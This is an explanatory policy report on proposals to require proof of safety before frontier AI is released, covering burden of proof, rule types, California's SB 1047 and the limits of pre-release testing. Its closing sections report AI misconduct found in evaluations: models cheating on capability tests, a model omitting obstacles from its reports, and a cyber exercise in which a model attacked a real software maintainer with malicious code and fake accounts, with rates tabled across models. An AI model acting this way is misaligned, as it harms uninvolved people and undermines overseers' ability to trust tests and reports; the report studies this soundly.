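# Government and public positions on requiring proof of safety before advanced AI is released

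## What does it mean to require proof of safety before release?

A requirement to prove safety before release would bar a company from offering a powerful AI system to the public until it had produced evidence that the system is safe enough. Software makers have usually decided for themselves when a product is ready, and anyone who thinks it dangerous has had to make that case, often after some harm has occurred. Since 2023, researchers, campaigners and legislators have proposed reversing this for the most capable AI. They use the same few words for their proposals ("testing", "vetting", "licensing", "proof"), but one word can refer to rules with very different effects.

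The proposals concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time. "General-purpose" means that one model can do many kinds of tasks, such as drafting a contract, writing software and explaining a chemical synthesis. Because "most capable" is too vague for a law, these models are usually defined by the amount of computation used to train them. California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any later training that adjusts the model. Its heavier duties apply to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. Computation is a rough proxy for danger. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024), a study of whether the methods of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would suit frontier models, reports complaints that such definitions include some harmless systems and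 miss some risky ones.

Release means making a model available outside the company that built it. Under the California law, a developer "deploys" a model when it lets a third party use, modify or copy it, but lending the model to an outside tester does not count. A rule about release does not cover internal use, meaning the company's own use of the model, unless legislators add a provision for it. California added one, which requires large developers to send a state emergency office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. Some developers go beyond selling access and publish a model's parameters, so that anyone can copy and run it. Nobody can recall such an open-weight model afterwards, so any decision to withhold it has to be made before release.

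### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof determines who must produce the evidence, and therefore who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. In a criminal trial the prosecution carries it, so a jury that remains in doubt must acquit. For AI, the question arose early in a dispute over responsible scaling policies, the voluntary rules under which companies test their own models for dangerous capabilities and decide how to proceed. Miotti (2025), in *Taking control*, a paper addressed to the 2023 UK AI Safety Summit, objected that these policies treat a model as safe until auditors show that it is dangerous. Miotti, who works for the campaign group Control AI, wanted companies to demonstrate safety first, as he says other high-risk industries must.

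*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes requiring developers to give regulators positive evidence that their activities keep certain risks below set limits. Passing tests would not be enough if the tests could have missed the danger. The evidence could cover the model's behavior, its internal workings, how the developer trained it and how well the company protects it. Engineers call a structured argument based on such evidence a safety case.

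In regulation, "safe" means that risk is below set limits, not that there is no risk. Wasil and colleagues take their model from nuclear power. US reactor designs must show an expected frequency of core damage below once in 10,000 years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also wants the risk of death from reactor accidents to stay under 0.1% of certain other risks that Americans already face, but a reactor that meets both limits can still melt down. For AI, the paper lists possible limits purely as illustration: 1 in 100,000 for a major security threat from AI-enabled biological weapons, and 1 in 1,000 for an economic shock that society has not prepared for. A working rule would also have to specify whether such a limit applies per model, per company or per year.

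Someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and the choice is partly political. Wasil and colleagues would have regulators set the threshold. California's law leaves it to companies, which must publish the thresholds they use. *The Frontier Act*, a 2026 bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, refers to "acceptable levels" of mitigation and defines a catastrophic risk as one of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This definition specifies which harms count but not how improbable they must be. Opponents of approval rules raise similar questions. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, for example, objects that "proven safe" sounds comforting until one asks who defines safety and how long the proof would take.

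### One doubtful model under five rules

Suppose that a company has finished a new frontier model and that evaluators have tested whether it could help an attacker cause mass deaths. The model did well on some tasks and badly on others, and the tasks only loosely resemble a real attack. The evaluators estimate that the chance of the model contributing to such an attack is between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000. The accepted level of risk is 1 in 100,000. (These numbers are invented, and real tests seldom produce such clear ones.) Because the accepted level falls inside the estimated range, nobody can show whether the model is safe enough.

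What happens next depends on the kind of rule in force. There are five, running roughly from the mildest to the strictest.

| Rule | Who must produce the evidence | Who judges it | If nobody can tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure rule | The developer | No authority; readers judge for themselves | The developer may release |
| Testing rule | Testers, with access from the developer | The testers report, the developer decides | The developer may release after the tests |
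| Power to block | The government, often using the developer's data | An agency, then a court if the developer sues | The developer may release, unless the law lets the agency act on doubt |
| Approval rule | The developer | The approving authority | The developer must hold the model back |
| Conditional prohibition | Those who want the ban lifted | Whoever the law names | Development remains illegal |

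California's law is a **disclosure rule**. Before or at the moment of release, a large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. No official has to find the results reassuring. The company in the example could publish "we do not know" and release the model the same day, as long as it made no materially false statement about the risk. However, the law also requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, so a company that had promised to hold back models it was unsure about would be in breach if it released this one. It could still change that promise if it published the new version and a justification within 30 days.

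**Testing rule.** Here outsiders examine the model, or get access to it, before release. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a compulsory version in the U.S. Senate, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Developers would have to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and model parameters on request. Releasing a model without complying would cost at least $1 million a day. This sounds severe, and the penalty is. But the condition for release is taking part, and the bill contains no pass mark. The department would write a report on the doubtful model, and the company could then release it. (The bill would also have the energy secretary recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress within 360 days, licensing requirements included, so a stricter rule might follow.)

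A testing rule can be weaker still. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposal for compulsory evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models. Under that proposal, CAISI could not have stopped a release, and a developer could have gone ahead without a finished evaluation if CAISI missed its deadline. The institute concluded that the requirement would be binding only to the extent that CAISI had enough staff to keep up. Hatheway (2026) notes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that CAISI's existing tests depend on voluntary agreements with developers, and argues that review without consequences is not meaningful oversight. The White House's executive order of June 2026 likewise describes a voluntary process and disclaims licensing, though the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think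 tank, doubts that the process is really voluntary. Testing produces information that any stricter rule would need, but it does not settle what to do when that information is inconclusive.

Under a **power to block**, the company may release a model unless the government steps in. The standard of proof matters about as much as the power itself. If the government has to show that the risk exceeds the accepted level, it fails in the example, because the true risk may be as low as 1 in a million. If the law lets an official act on reasonable suspicion, the same test results might be enough to stop the release. A group of US senators was negotiating a power to block in September 2026. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, the government could have stopped certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could have contested the decision in federal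 court. The senators had not settled how much power to grant, and by mid-September they had published no text. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that the talks had stalled by the end of the month.

The word "proof" can be misleading. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that, in the same negotiations, the senators also debated letting the commerce secretary request proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. That would make a company provide evidence about its own conduct, but a company can take every reasonable step and still have a model that no one can show is safe.

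Only an **approval rule** moves the burden of proof fully to the developer. Under Carpenter and Ezell's definition of approval regulation, the regulator must both require tests and use the results to decide whether the firm may proceed. The company in the example must show that the risk is below 1 in 100,000, but its evidence cannot rule out a risk of 1 in 1,000, so it cannot release the model. It may run better tests, add safeguards or offer a more restricted version, and apply again. Senator Bernie Sanders called for such a rule in another U.S. Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). The bill would halt the building of AI data centers until Congress had passed laws meeting several conditions, one of which is that the federal government review and approve AI products before release. The details of an approval rule could weaken it too. If approval were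 automatic whenever the regulator missed a deadline, the rule would in effect become a testing rule when the regulator was overworked.

A **conditional prohibition** bans the development of some kind of AI until stated conditions hold. It applies earlier than the other four rules, which begin with a finished or nearly finished model. A summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a 2026 bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, describes a pause on advanced AI development that would last until a new federal regulator had clear rules and a process for reviewing models. The bill would also ban superintelligence, roughly AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks. Sanders's office says that ban would be permanent, so only the pause is conditional.

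Proposed bans differ in what would end them. The Sanders–Casar pause would end once the required institution existed, regardless of what had been learned about safety by then, and developers would then face its reviews. A public statement by the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and others, which the data center bill quotes, calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. This condition is harder to meet, and it is unclear who would declare the consensus reached. If either kind of ban covered the model in the example, the company could not lawfully have built it, and test results this mixed would be unlikely to persuade scientists that a ban should be lifted.

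The ranking by strictness is only approximate. A nervous official with the power to block releases on suspicion could stop more models than a lenient approval authority would. A country can also have several of these rules at once, alongside lawsuits and professional standards. Carpenter and Ezell note that this is normal in fields that use approval. But strictly speaking, someone who supports "mandatory testing" supports a rule that lets a model whose safety is in doubt reach the public.

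### The comparison with medicines

The approval rule for new drugs is the best known and the usual comparison in this debate. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, called for models to be released only once "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (quoted by Tech Jacks Solutions).

Carpenter and Ezell describe how new drugs are approved. A firm tests a new molecule on animals and then on people, in stages. Phase I trials look for basic toxicity in people without the disease, and Phase II and III trials examine safety and effectiveness in patients. The firm must register the drug with the regulator before the human trials begin, so the regulator knows about the trials and sees results at about the same time as the firm. The firm then submits a massive dossier, on which the regulator bases its decision. The firm pays for all this and bears the burden of proof throughout,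 so it cannot sell the drug if the trials are inconclusive. Firms also test more than they otherwise would, because the regulator's standard is usually higher than their own. Most of the cost comes from the experiments rather than the regulator's final decision.

After approving a drug, the regulator can still order further trials, change the label or take the drug off the market, but it seems to have less power over the firm than before. Carpenter and Ezell cite a count of the further studies that firms had committed to carry out on drugs the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, the firms had fulfilled 26 of the 85 commitments.

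A drug regulator accepts more harm when a drug's benefit is greater, whereas the nuclear limits do not vary with benefit. The regulator may approve a treatment for a lethal cancer even if it damages the liver, but would not approve a headache pill with the same side effect. The AI Now Institute (2024), a research group critical of the industry, applies the same reasoning to AI. It argues that some potential for harm will always remain, so a regulator would have to ask whether the benefits outweigh it. The institute finds that clear evidence about the specific benefits is also lacking.

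The harms of a general-purpose model are harder to measure than those of a drug. Doctors can detect liver damage, statisticians can model its frequency, and a large enough trial will usually reveal it if it is common. Carpenter and Ezell write that for most drugs the list of things that could go wrong is manageable, and regulators know where to look. A frontier model has no single use and no fixed population of patients, and some of the harms people fear from it have never happened, so there may be no frequency to estimate. A drug company with a doubtful result can often enrol more patients, but the developer in the example may not know which further test would narrow its range. Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval for AI, and they think that better evaluation methods and experience with milder rules could fill some of these gaps.

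## Where did the demand come from, and how did lawmakers first treat it?

Before 2023, the demand for proof of safety appeared only in general terms. In January 2017, AI researchers, economists, lawyers and philosophers met at Asilomar, California, and agreed on 23 principles for responsible AI. About 1,200 experts endorsed them, according to *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a legislative analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. One principle was that AI systems should be safe throughout their working life, "and verifiably so where applicable and feasible", which left developers free to argue that verification was not feasible.

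The White House came closer in October 2022 with its *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which advised developers to show through testing before deployment that automated systems were safe and effective, and to be prepared not to deploy them. The advice was not binding, and officials aimed it more at software that affects people's rights and opportunities, for example in hiring or lending, than at general-purpose models.

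### A pause letter and a licensing plan

OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model, on March 14, 2023. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter called on all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not stop quickly. More than 31,000 people signed, including Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook.

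Besides the six-month pause, the signatories wanted powerful systems to be "developed only once we are confident" that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable, a condition with no end date. The greater a system's potential effects, the better justified the confidence would have to be. During the pause, companies and outside experts were to write shared safety protocols that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The phrase comes from criminal law, but here the developer would have to meet the standard. As legal precedent, the letter's footnote cites a much weaker standard, a principle of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that AI systems should not "pose unreasonable safety risk". A system can meet the OECD's standard even if considerable doubt about its safety remains. Legislators later tried versions of both standards, and the weaker one lasted longer.

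The letter asked for what this report calls a conditional prohibition, which would be voluntary at first and apply to training, not release. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI Experiments* (2023) explained that companies could keep selling systems already on the market.

Congress considered licensing instead. At a Senate hearing on May 16, 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a new agency that would license powerful models. *Overview of the First U.S. Senate Hearing on the Oversight of A.I.*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, records his suggestion of "a combination of licensing and testing requirements". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry, wanted a safety review like the FDA's. Christina Montgomery of IBM preferred rules for specific high-risk uses. In Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*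 of the hearing, she argues for regulating AI at "the point at which technology meets society", which would leave the models themselves largely unregulated.

Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever coming to the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them". He contrasted this with the early internet, when Congress shielded online platforms from liability to give them room to grow, and said he was not sure he was happy with the outcome. According to Pillsbury, another law firm, Durbin and three colleagues, including the Republican Lindsey Graham, supported a federal AI agency.

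The subcommittee's leaders, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, turned the proposal into a one-page outline that September. The text from the Office of Senator Blumenthal would require companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, to register with an independent oversight body. To hold a license, they would need programs for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and incident reporting. AGORA, a database of AI policies, summarizes the outline as a licensing regime in its entry *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023).

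But a license of this kind would not prove that a model was safe. Its conditions concerned the developer's procedures, and the senators' outline set no standard that a model's test results had to meet. Unless the oversight body added more requirements, companies would need approval, but their models would only need to be tested. The company with the doubtful model in the previous section could therefore have held a license, tested the model, learned nothing conclusive and still complied.

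### *Taking control* and the governments' first answers

Miotti wrote *Taking control* in October 2023 (a later copy bears a 2025 date), shortly before the British government held the first international AI safety summit. The paper went well beyond licensing, combining a prohibition with an approval rule, both based on the computation used in training. Above 10^24 operations, only a single international consortium could build AI. Below that cap but above a lower "danger threshold", for which Miotti gave no figure, a company could proceed only after convincing a regulator that the risk of human extinction was acceptably low. Models below that threshold would stay unregulated. The cap is a hundredth of the computation at which California's present law begins to apply, so the models whose developers must now publish safety information there would have been illegal for any company to build.

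The paper gives examples of what a developer might have to show: that it understands how its system reaches conclusions, that the system cannot deceive people on its own initiative, and that breaking the system's safeguards would cost an attacker more than, say, $100,000. Miotti concedes that AI experts did not know how to show such things and that developers might have to invent new methods. An approval rule on these terms would therefore have halted development above the danger threshold until someone worked out how to meet them.

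Beyond the burden of proof, Miotti objected that a company could drop its own scaling policy if it judged a competitor to be more dangerous, and that the tests would need a complete list of dangerous capabilities, which nobody had. Another objection, that the policies did not commit a company to any specific action after it found a danger, was too broad. In its first policy, published that September, Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models, although nobody outside the company could enforce the promise.

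President Biden responded on October 30, 2023, with Executive Order 14110. It used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defense, to make companies report to the Commerce Department when they trained models with more than 10^26 operations. The reports had to include the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm. The order gave officials no power to stop a release, even if a report was alarming.

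The summit opened at Bletchley Park two days later. Miotti had said beforehand that an adequate result would be for governments to agree in principle that the safety of very advanced AI systems "must be proven before they can ...". The 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration, including China and the United States, did not agree to that. They acknowledged that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm and said its developers had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing. Leading companies also voluntarily agreed to let governments test some models before release.

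At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks containing risk thresholds. They also promised not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they could not keep below those thresholds. As written, this comes close to accepting the burden of proof, but the commitments were voluntary, and each company would choose its own thresholds and judge its own evidence.

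That spring, four senators, including the Republican Mitt Romney and the Democrat Jack Reed, proposed federal oversight of the largest models. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Reed's office, describes safeguards against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear dangers, which an agency or coordinating body would oversee. Congress did not enact the framework, and the more consequential attempt at a binding rule took place in California.

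### How California's SB 1047 changed

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 on February 7, 2024. Its first version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), required a developer to decide before training whether it could make a "positive safety determination" about a model. To do so, the developer had to be able to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had, or came close to having, a hazardous capability, while leaving a margin for safety and allowing for later modifications. Hazardous capabilities included making it significantly easier to cause mass casualties with a biological weapon, or to cause $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

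The bill's positive safety determination was in practice a way out of most of the bill's duties, not a condition of release. It resembled a demand for proof of safety in that the standard was high, because a developer cannot exclude a danger merely by failing to find it. But the developer made the determination alone and certified it, under penalty of perjury, to a new state office called the Frontier Model Division. No official had to agree. A developer that could not make the determination could still train its model if it protected the model against theft, built in a way to shut it down and wrote a detailed safety protocol. After further testing and safeguards against misuse, it could also release the model, unless an "unreasonable risk" remained.

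Legislators weakened the provision and then removed it. That spring, an amended version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) replaced "require" with "authorize", so developers could choose whether to seek a determination. By June, the drafters had renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption", and a developer seeking one had to give "reasonable assurance" that its model was not hazardous.

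The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, called this a catch-22 because a developer has to train a model in order to test it, but had to vouch for the model before training it. That complaint was sound, but the Chamber also claimed that the bill would prevent companies from training frontier models altogether. This was wrong, at least for the February text, which let companies train without a determination if they accepted the other duties. The Assembly privacy committee's own reason for dropping the exemption was that the bill assumed models above a certain size were inherently risky, so it made little sense to exempt some of them from its requirements.

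Other parts of the bill became stricter at the same hearing. The committee noticed that the existing text only told developers to "refrain" from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, which arguably only required them to try not to. It replaced this with a plain prohibition. It also proposed requiring developers, from 2028, to obtain a certificate of compliance from a state-accredited private auditor before releasing a model. The committee denied that the bill created a state licensing regime, and it was right that no state official would have judged each model. But the certificate brought the June version closer to an approval rule than the February one, even though the positive safety determination had been removed.

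Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, objected in a July letter to the Assembly's appropriations chair. Anthropic (2024) agreed that companies lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks, but it opposed "pre-harm enforcement", which would let the state sue over the quality of a company's precautions, including whether its tests gave reasonable assurance of safety, before any harm had occurred. The company said its leaders had spent months refining a safety policy, and the first product launch under it still exposed many ambiguities. It argued that state officials with less experience might write rules that were burdensome, ineffective or both. Anthropic wanted companies to publish safety plans of their own design and to face liability if a deficient plan contributed to a catastrophe.

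Wiener accepted much of this on August 15. Nathan Calvin, who worked for one of the bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, explains in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the amendments replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout the bill. The stated reason was that models can behave unexpectedly and developers cannot foresee every harm. Reasonable care is also the usual standard in American injury law, so courts know how to apply it.

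| Version | What the developer had to show | Who judged before release | When the state could seek the largest penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | To escape most duties, that it could "reasonably exclude" a hazardous capability | The developer | After any violation |
| June 2024, as the committee amended it | "Reasonable assurance" that the model posed no unreasonable risk | The developer and, from 2028, an accredited auditor | After any violation |
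| August 2024, as passed | "Reasonable care" to prevent critical harm | The developer, with yearly audits from 2026 | After a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat |

The change from assurance to care shifted the focus from the model to the company's conduct, so a developer with inconclusive test results could meet the new standard more easily. In a lawsuit, California's attorney general would also have had to prove that the company was careless. The text the California Legislature passed lists facts a court should consider, including how the company's safety protocol compared with those of similar developers. That comparison would have favored a lax company if the whole industry was lax.

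The final bill kept the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and extended it to a company's internal use of such a model beyond training and evaluation. In effect, the state could have blocked a model by going to court, where it would have carried the burden of proof. If a model's safety was in doubt, the attorney general would have had to persuade a judge that the uncertain risk was unreasonable. The bill set no numerical threshold for unreasonable risk, so the judge might have agreed.

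Anthropic's influence on the August changes is hard to measure. IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*, from an association of privacy professionals, cites a TechCrunch report that many of them followed the company's suggestions. The texts are consistent with that report. Anthropic had asked Wiener to abolish the Frontier Model Division, drop the references to perjury and make the quality of a company's safety plan a factor in judging reasonable care, and he did all three. He did not grant its requests to extend the deadline for reporting safety incidents from 72 hours to 15 days or to drop the identity checks on large buyers of computing power. Trade associations had been pressing against the bill for longer, and Calvin credits the changes to industry, academic and open-source groups together.

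### The veto

The bill went to Governor Gavin Newsom after a 29–9 vote in the state Senate (Office of Senator Wiener, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*). By then people disagreed even about what it required. *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), a Brookings commentary published two days before the veto, argues that opponents had misstated, among other things, how confident developers would need to be that a model was safe.

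Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly that the bill selected models by their cost and computation instead of their risk. He argued that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". A large model would face stringent standards even for basic functions, whether or not anyone used it with sensitive data or for critical decisions. He also warned against curtailing innovation in California, home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

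The governor agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he wanted regulation to rest on "empirical evidence and science", and he praised federal work on guarding against "demonstrable risks". His message does not discuss the burden of proof, but regulating only demonstrable risks places that burden on whoever wants to regulate. The point about computation probably explains less of the veto than its prominence suggests, because a year later Newsom signed SB 53, the disclosure law described in the previous section, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. A more important difference may be that SB 53 does not ban releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk.

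### Where the parties stood in December 2025

Even the federal duty to report ended when President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. In December he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with his administration's policy of light regulation.

Altman had changed position as well. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, Senator Ted Cruz asked how harmful a European-style system of prior approval would be for the United States, and Altman replied that it would be disastrous. Anthropic, by contrast, had endorsed SB 53, which closely resembles the plan in its 2024 letter.

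Hawley and Blumenthal still wanted a federal rule. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) describes their September bill as barring a model from release until it met safety criteria. But the bill required only testing, as the previous section explained, and was in that respect milder than the licensing they had outlined two years earlier.

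Campaigners had moved toward prohibition. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence, described in the previous section. It called for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, until there was scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence* (Hardin, 2026) lists an unusual mix of signatories, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, Prince Harry and five Nobel laureates.

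Russell, who signed both the 2023 letter and the 2025 statement, said the statement was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures. That describes its first condition, safety, better than its second, public support, since a developer with a flawless safety case would still have to wait for that support. But the statement was narrower than the 2023 letter, which would have stopped the next generation of models after GPT-4. Under the statement, companies could keep releasing any model short of superintelligence without proving anything about its safety.

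## What can tests before release show?

Most of the evidence developers now offer for a new model's safety comes from tests. Developers describe the results in a system card, a report that accompanies the model. OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17, the day it released GPT-6.2 Astra, its latest flagship model. The card covers the model's ability to help with biological, chemical and cyber attacks and to help improve AI, the safeguards against misuse, and the model's own behavior.

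### Four kinds of evidence

Capability evaluations measure whether a model can do something dangerous, such as guide a novice through making a pathogen or break into a protected network. Testers cannot let the model actually do these things, so they set tasks that stand in for parts of them. The developer usually runs these tests and compares the scores with thresholds it chose itself. OpenAI has two thresholds, High and Critical, and requires stronger safeguards for a model that reaches them. A low score shows only that the model could not do these tasks when these testers asked, with the tools and time they allowed. Someone with better tools or more patience might get the model to do more.

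High scores can also mislead, because a model that exploits a flaw in a task can appear to have a skill it lacks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that models cheated in all of the institute's capability evaluations.

A highly capable model may still be safe to release if its safeguards hold. To test them, experts act as attackers and try to get help that the model should refuse, such as by disguising the purpose of a request or spreading it over a long conversation. They usually have to get past both the refusals that the model learned in training and separate programs, called classifiers, that screen requests and answers. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, examined both layers of GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. According to its *GPT-6.2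 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio received one version with the classifiers switched off, another with no biological safeguards, and others with the full protection that customers would get.

With the classifiers off, an early version rarely refused requests for help in evading biosecurity screening. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every such request. The fully protected versions had refused throughout, so testing only the finished product would have missed this weakness. Users of an open-weight model could leave the classifiers out. Passing this kind of test means that the safeguards held against the methods these attackers tried.

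Apart from being misused, a model that works for hours with tools may overstep its instructions when nobody wants it to. Tests of behavior, often called alignment evaluations, give a model a goal, tools and an opportunity to break the rules, usually in a simulated workplace or network. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* contrasts these evaluations, which have to establish whether a model will misbehave when it gets the chance, with capability evaluations, which test what it can do. Both developers and outside groups run alignment evaluations. For GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI adopted one that could block internal use of the model.

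GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as its predecessor on most of OpenAI's alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But OpenAI acknowledged in its launch announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, that in two tests the model more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. A good test result is evidence that the model behaves well in similar situations, provided it behaves the same when nobody is testing it.

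Outside evaluators use all of these methods. Their results deserve extra weight because they have no product to launch and may try tests the developer did not think of. AISI had studied more than 30 frontier systems by the end of 2025, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes alignment tests by AISI and Apollo Research. But outside evaluators can test only the version they receive, and only while they have access to it. If the developer changes the model afterwards, their findings may no longer apply.

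### How many clean trials would be enough?

Suppose testers run n independent trials and the model never fails. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of passing every trial is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%, since a model with any higher rate would pass every trial less than one time in 20. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

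So 100 clean trials are compatible with a failure rate as high as 3%, and 3,000 with a rate as high as 1 in 1,000. Showing that the rate is at most 1 in 100,000, the limit in the earlier example of the doubtful model, takes about 300,000 clean trials. If the model fails once, the number rises to about 470,000. Testers can fairly easily use a script to ask a chatbot 300,000 short questions. It would be much harder to run 300,000 simulated cyberattacks that each take hours, or to have biologists judge 300,000 long conversations.

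This is only the rate per trial, but a limit on risk may apply to everything a model does in a year. If 1,000 would-be attackers each made one serious attempt to get help from the model, and every failure of the safeguards led to an attack, the failure rate per attempt would have to be below 1 in 100 million to keep the total risk below 1 in 100,000. Testers would need 300 million trials without a failure to show that.

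The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use. Running one scenario a thousand times reveals little about a scenario that nobody thought of, and AISI has cautioned that its own alignment tests cover a limited number of scenarios. The assumption is especially weak for deliberate misuse, because attackers do not pick their requests at random. Someone who finds a method that works will use it again and may share it, so a safeguard that fails against one request in a million could fail every time against the people it most needs to stop.

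### The test that reached real people

On July 28, 2026, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. The institute had been running a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 122 runs of the exercise with several models. In 10 of them, a model took unauthorized action on the live internet against real people and organizations. Nine of those 10 were among the 43 runs with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, according to the company's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

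In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project unrelated to the exercise and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, to give the model the tools a real attacker would have, and the model ran without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its general-release models. The incident therefore does not show that an ordinary customer's model would have done the same. But Anthropic had already deployed Mythos 5 in June, so this evidence about its behavior came after release.

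To find out why it happened, AISI's researchers then replayed the incident in a simulation from just before the model submitted the code (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real, uninvolved person. Even with all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs. When they added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25.

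Yet when the researchers gave Mythos 5 the same information and asked it directly, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. A test made up only of questions about right and wrong would have missed the problem. Most of the other models in the experiment showed a similar gap between behavior and answers, although for some it narrowed or vanished when the researchers reworded the question.

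To see how common the behavior was, Järviniemi and colleagues wrote 100 simulated scenarios, each a cybersecurity challenge with a permitted target. They ran eight models through them with the models' cyber classifiers off. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. The last column gives the main reason for stopping short that appeared in the models' written reasoning.

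| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
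| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical barriers |

The two clean results are weaker evidence than they seem. By the 3/n rule, 500 clean runs limit GPT-5.5's failure rate to about 0.6%. But GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it ran into obstacles or expected to, so it might do worse where attacking is easier, or if it were more capable. For Opus 5.5, 300 clean runs give a limit of 1%. But those were 100 scenarios run three times each, and repeat runs are not fully independent. If the model always acted the same way in a given scenario, there would effectively be only 100 trials, and the limit would be 3%. Opus 5.5 also showed more signs of recognizing the test than Mythos 5 did.

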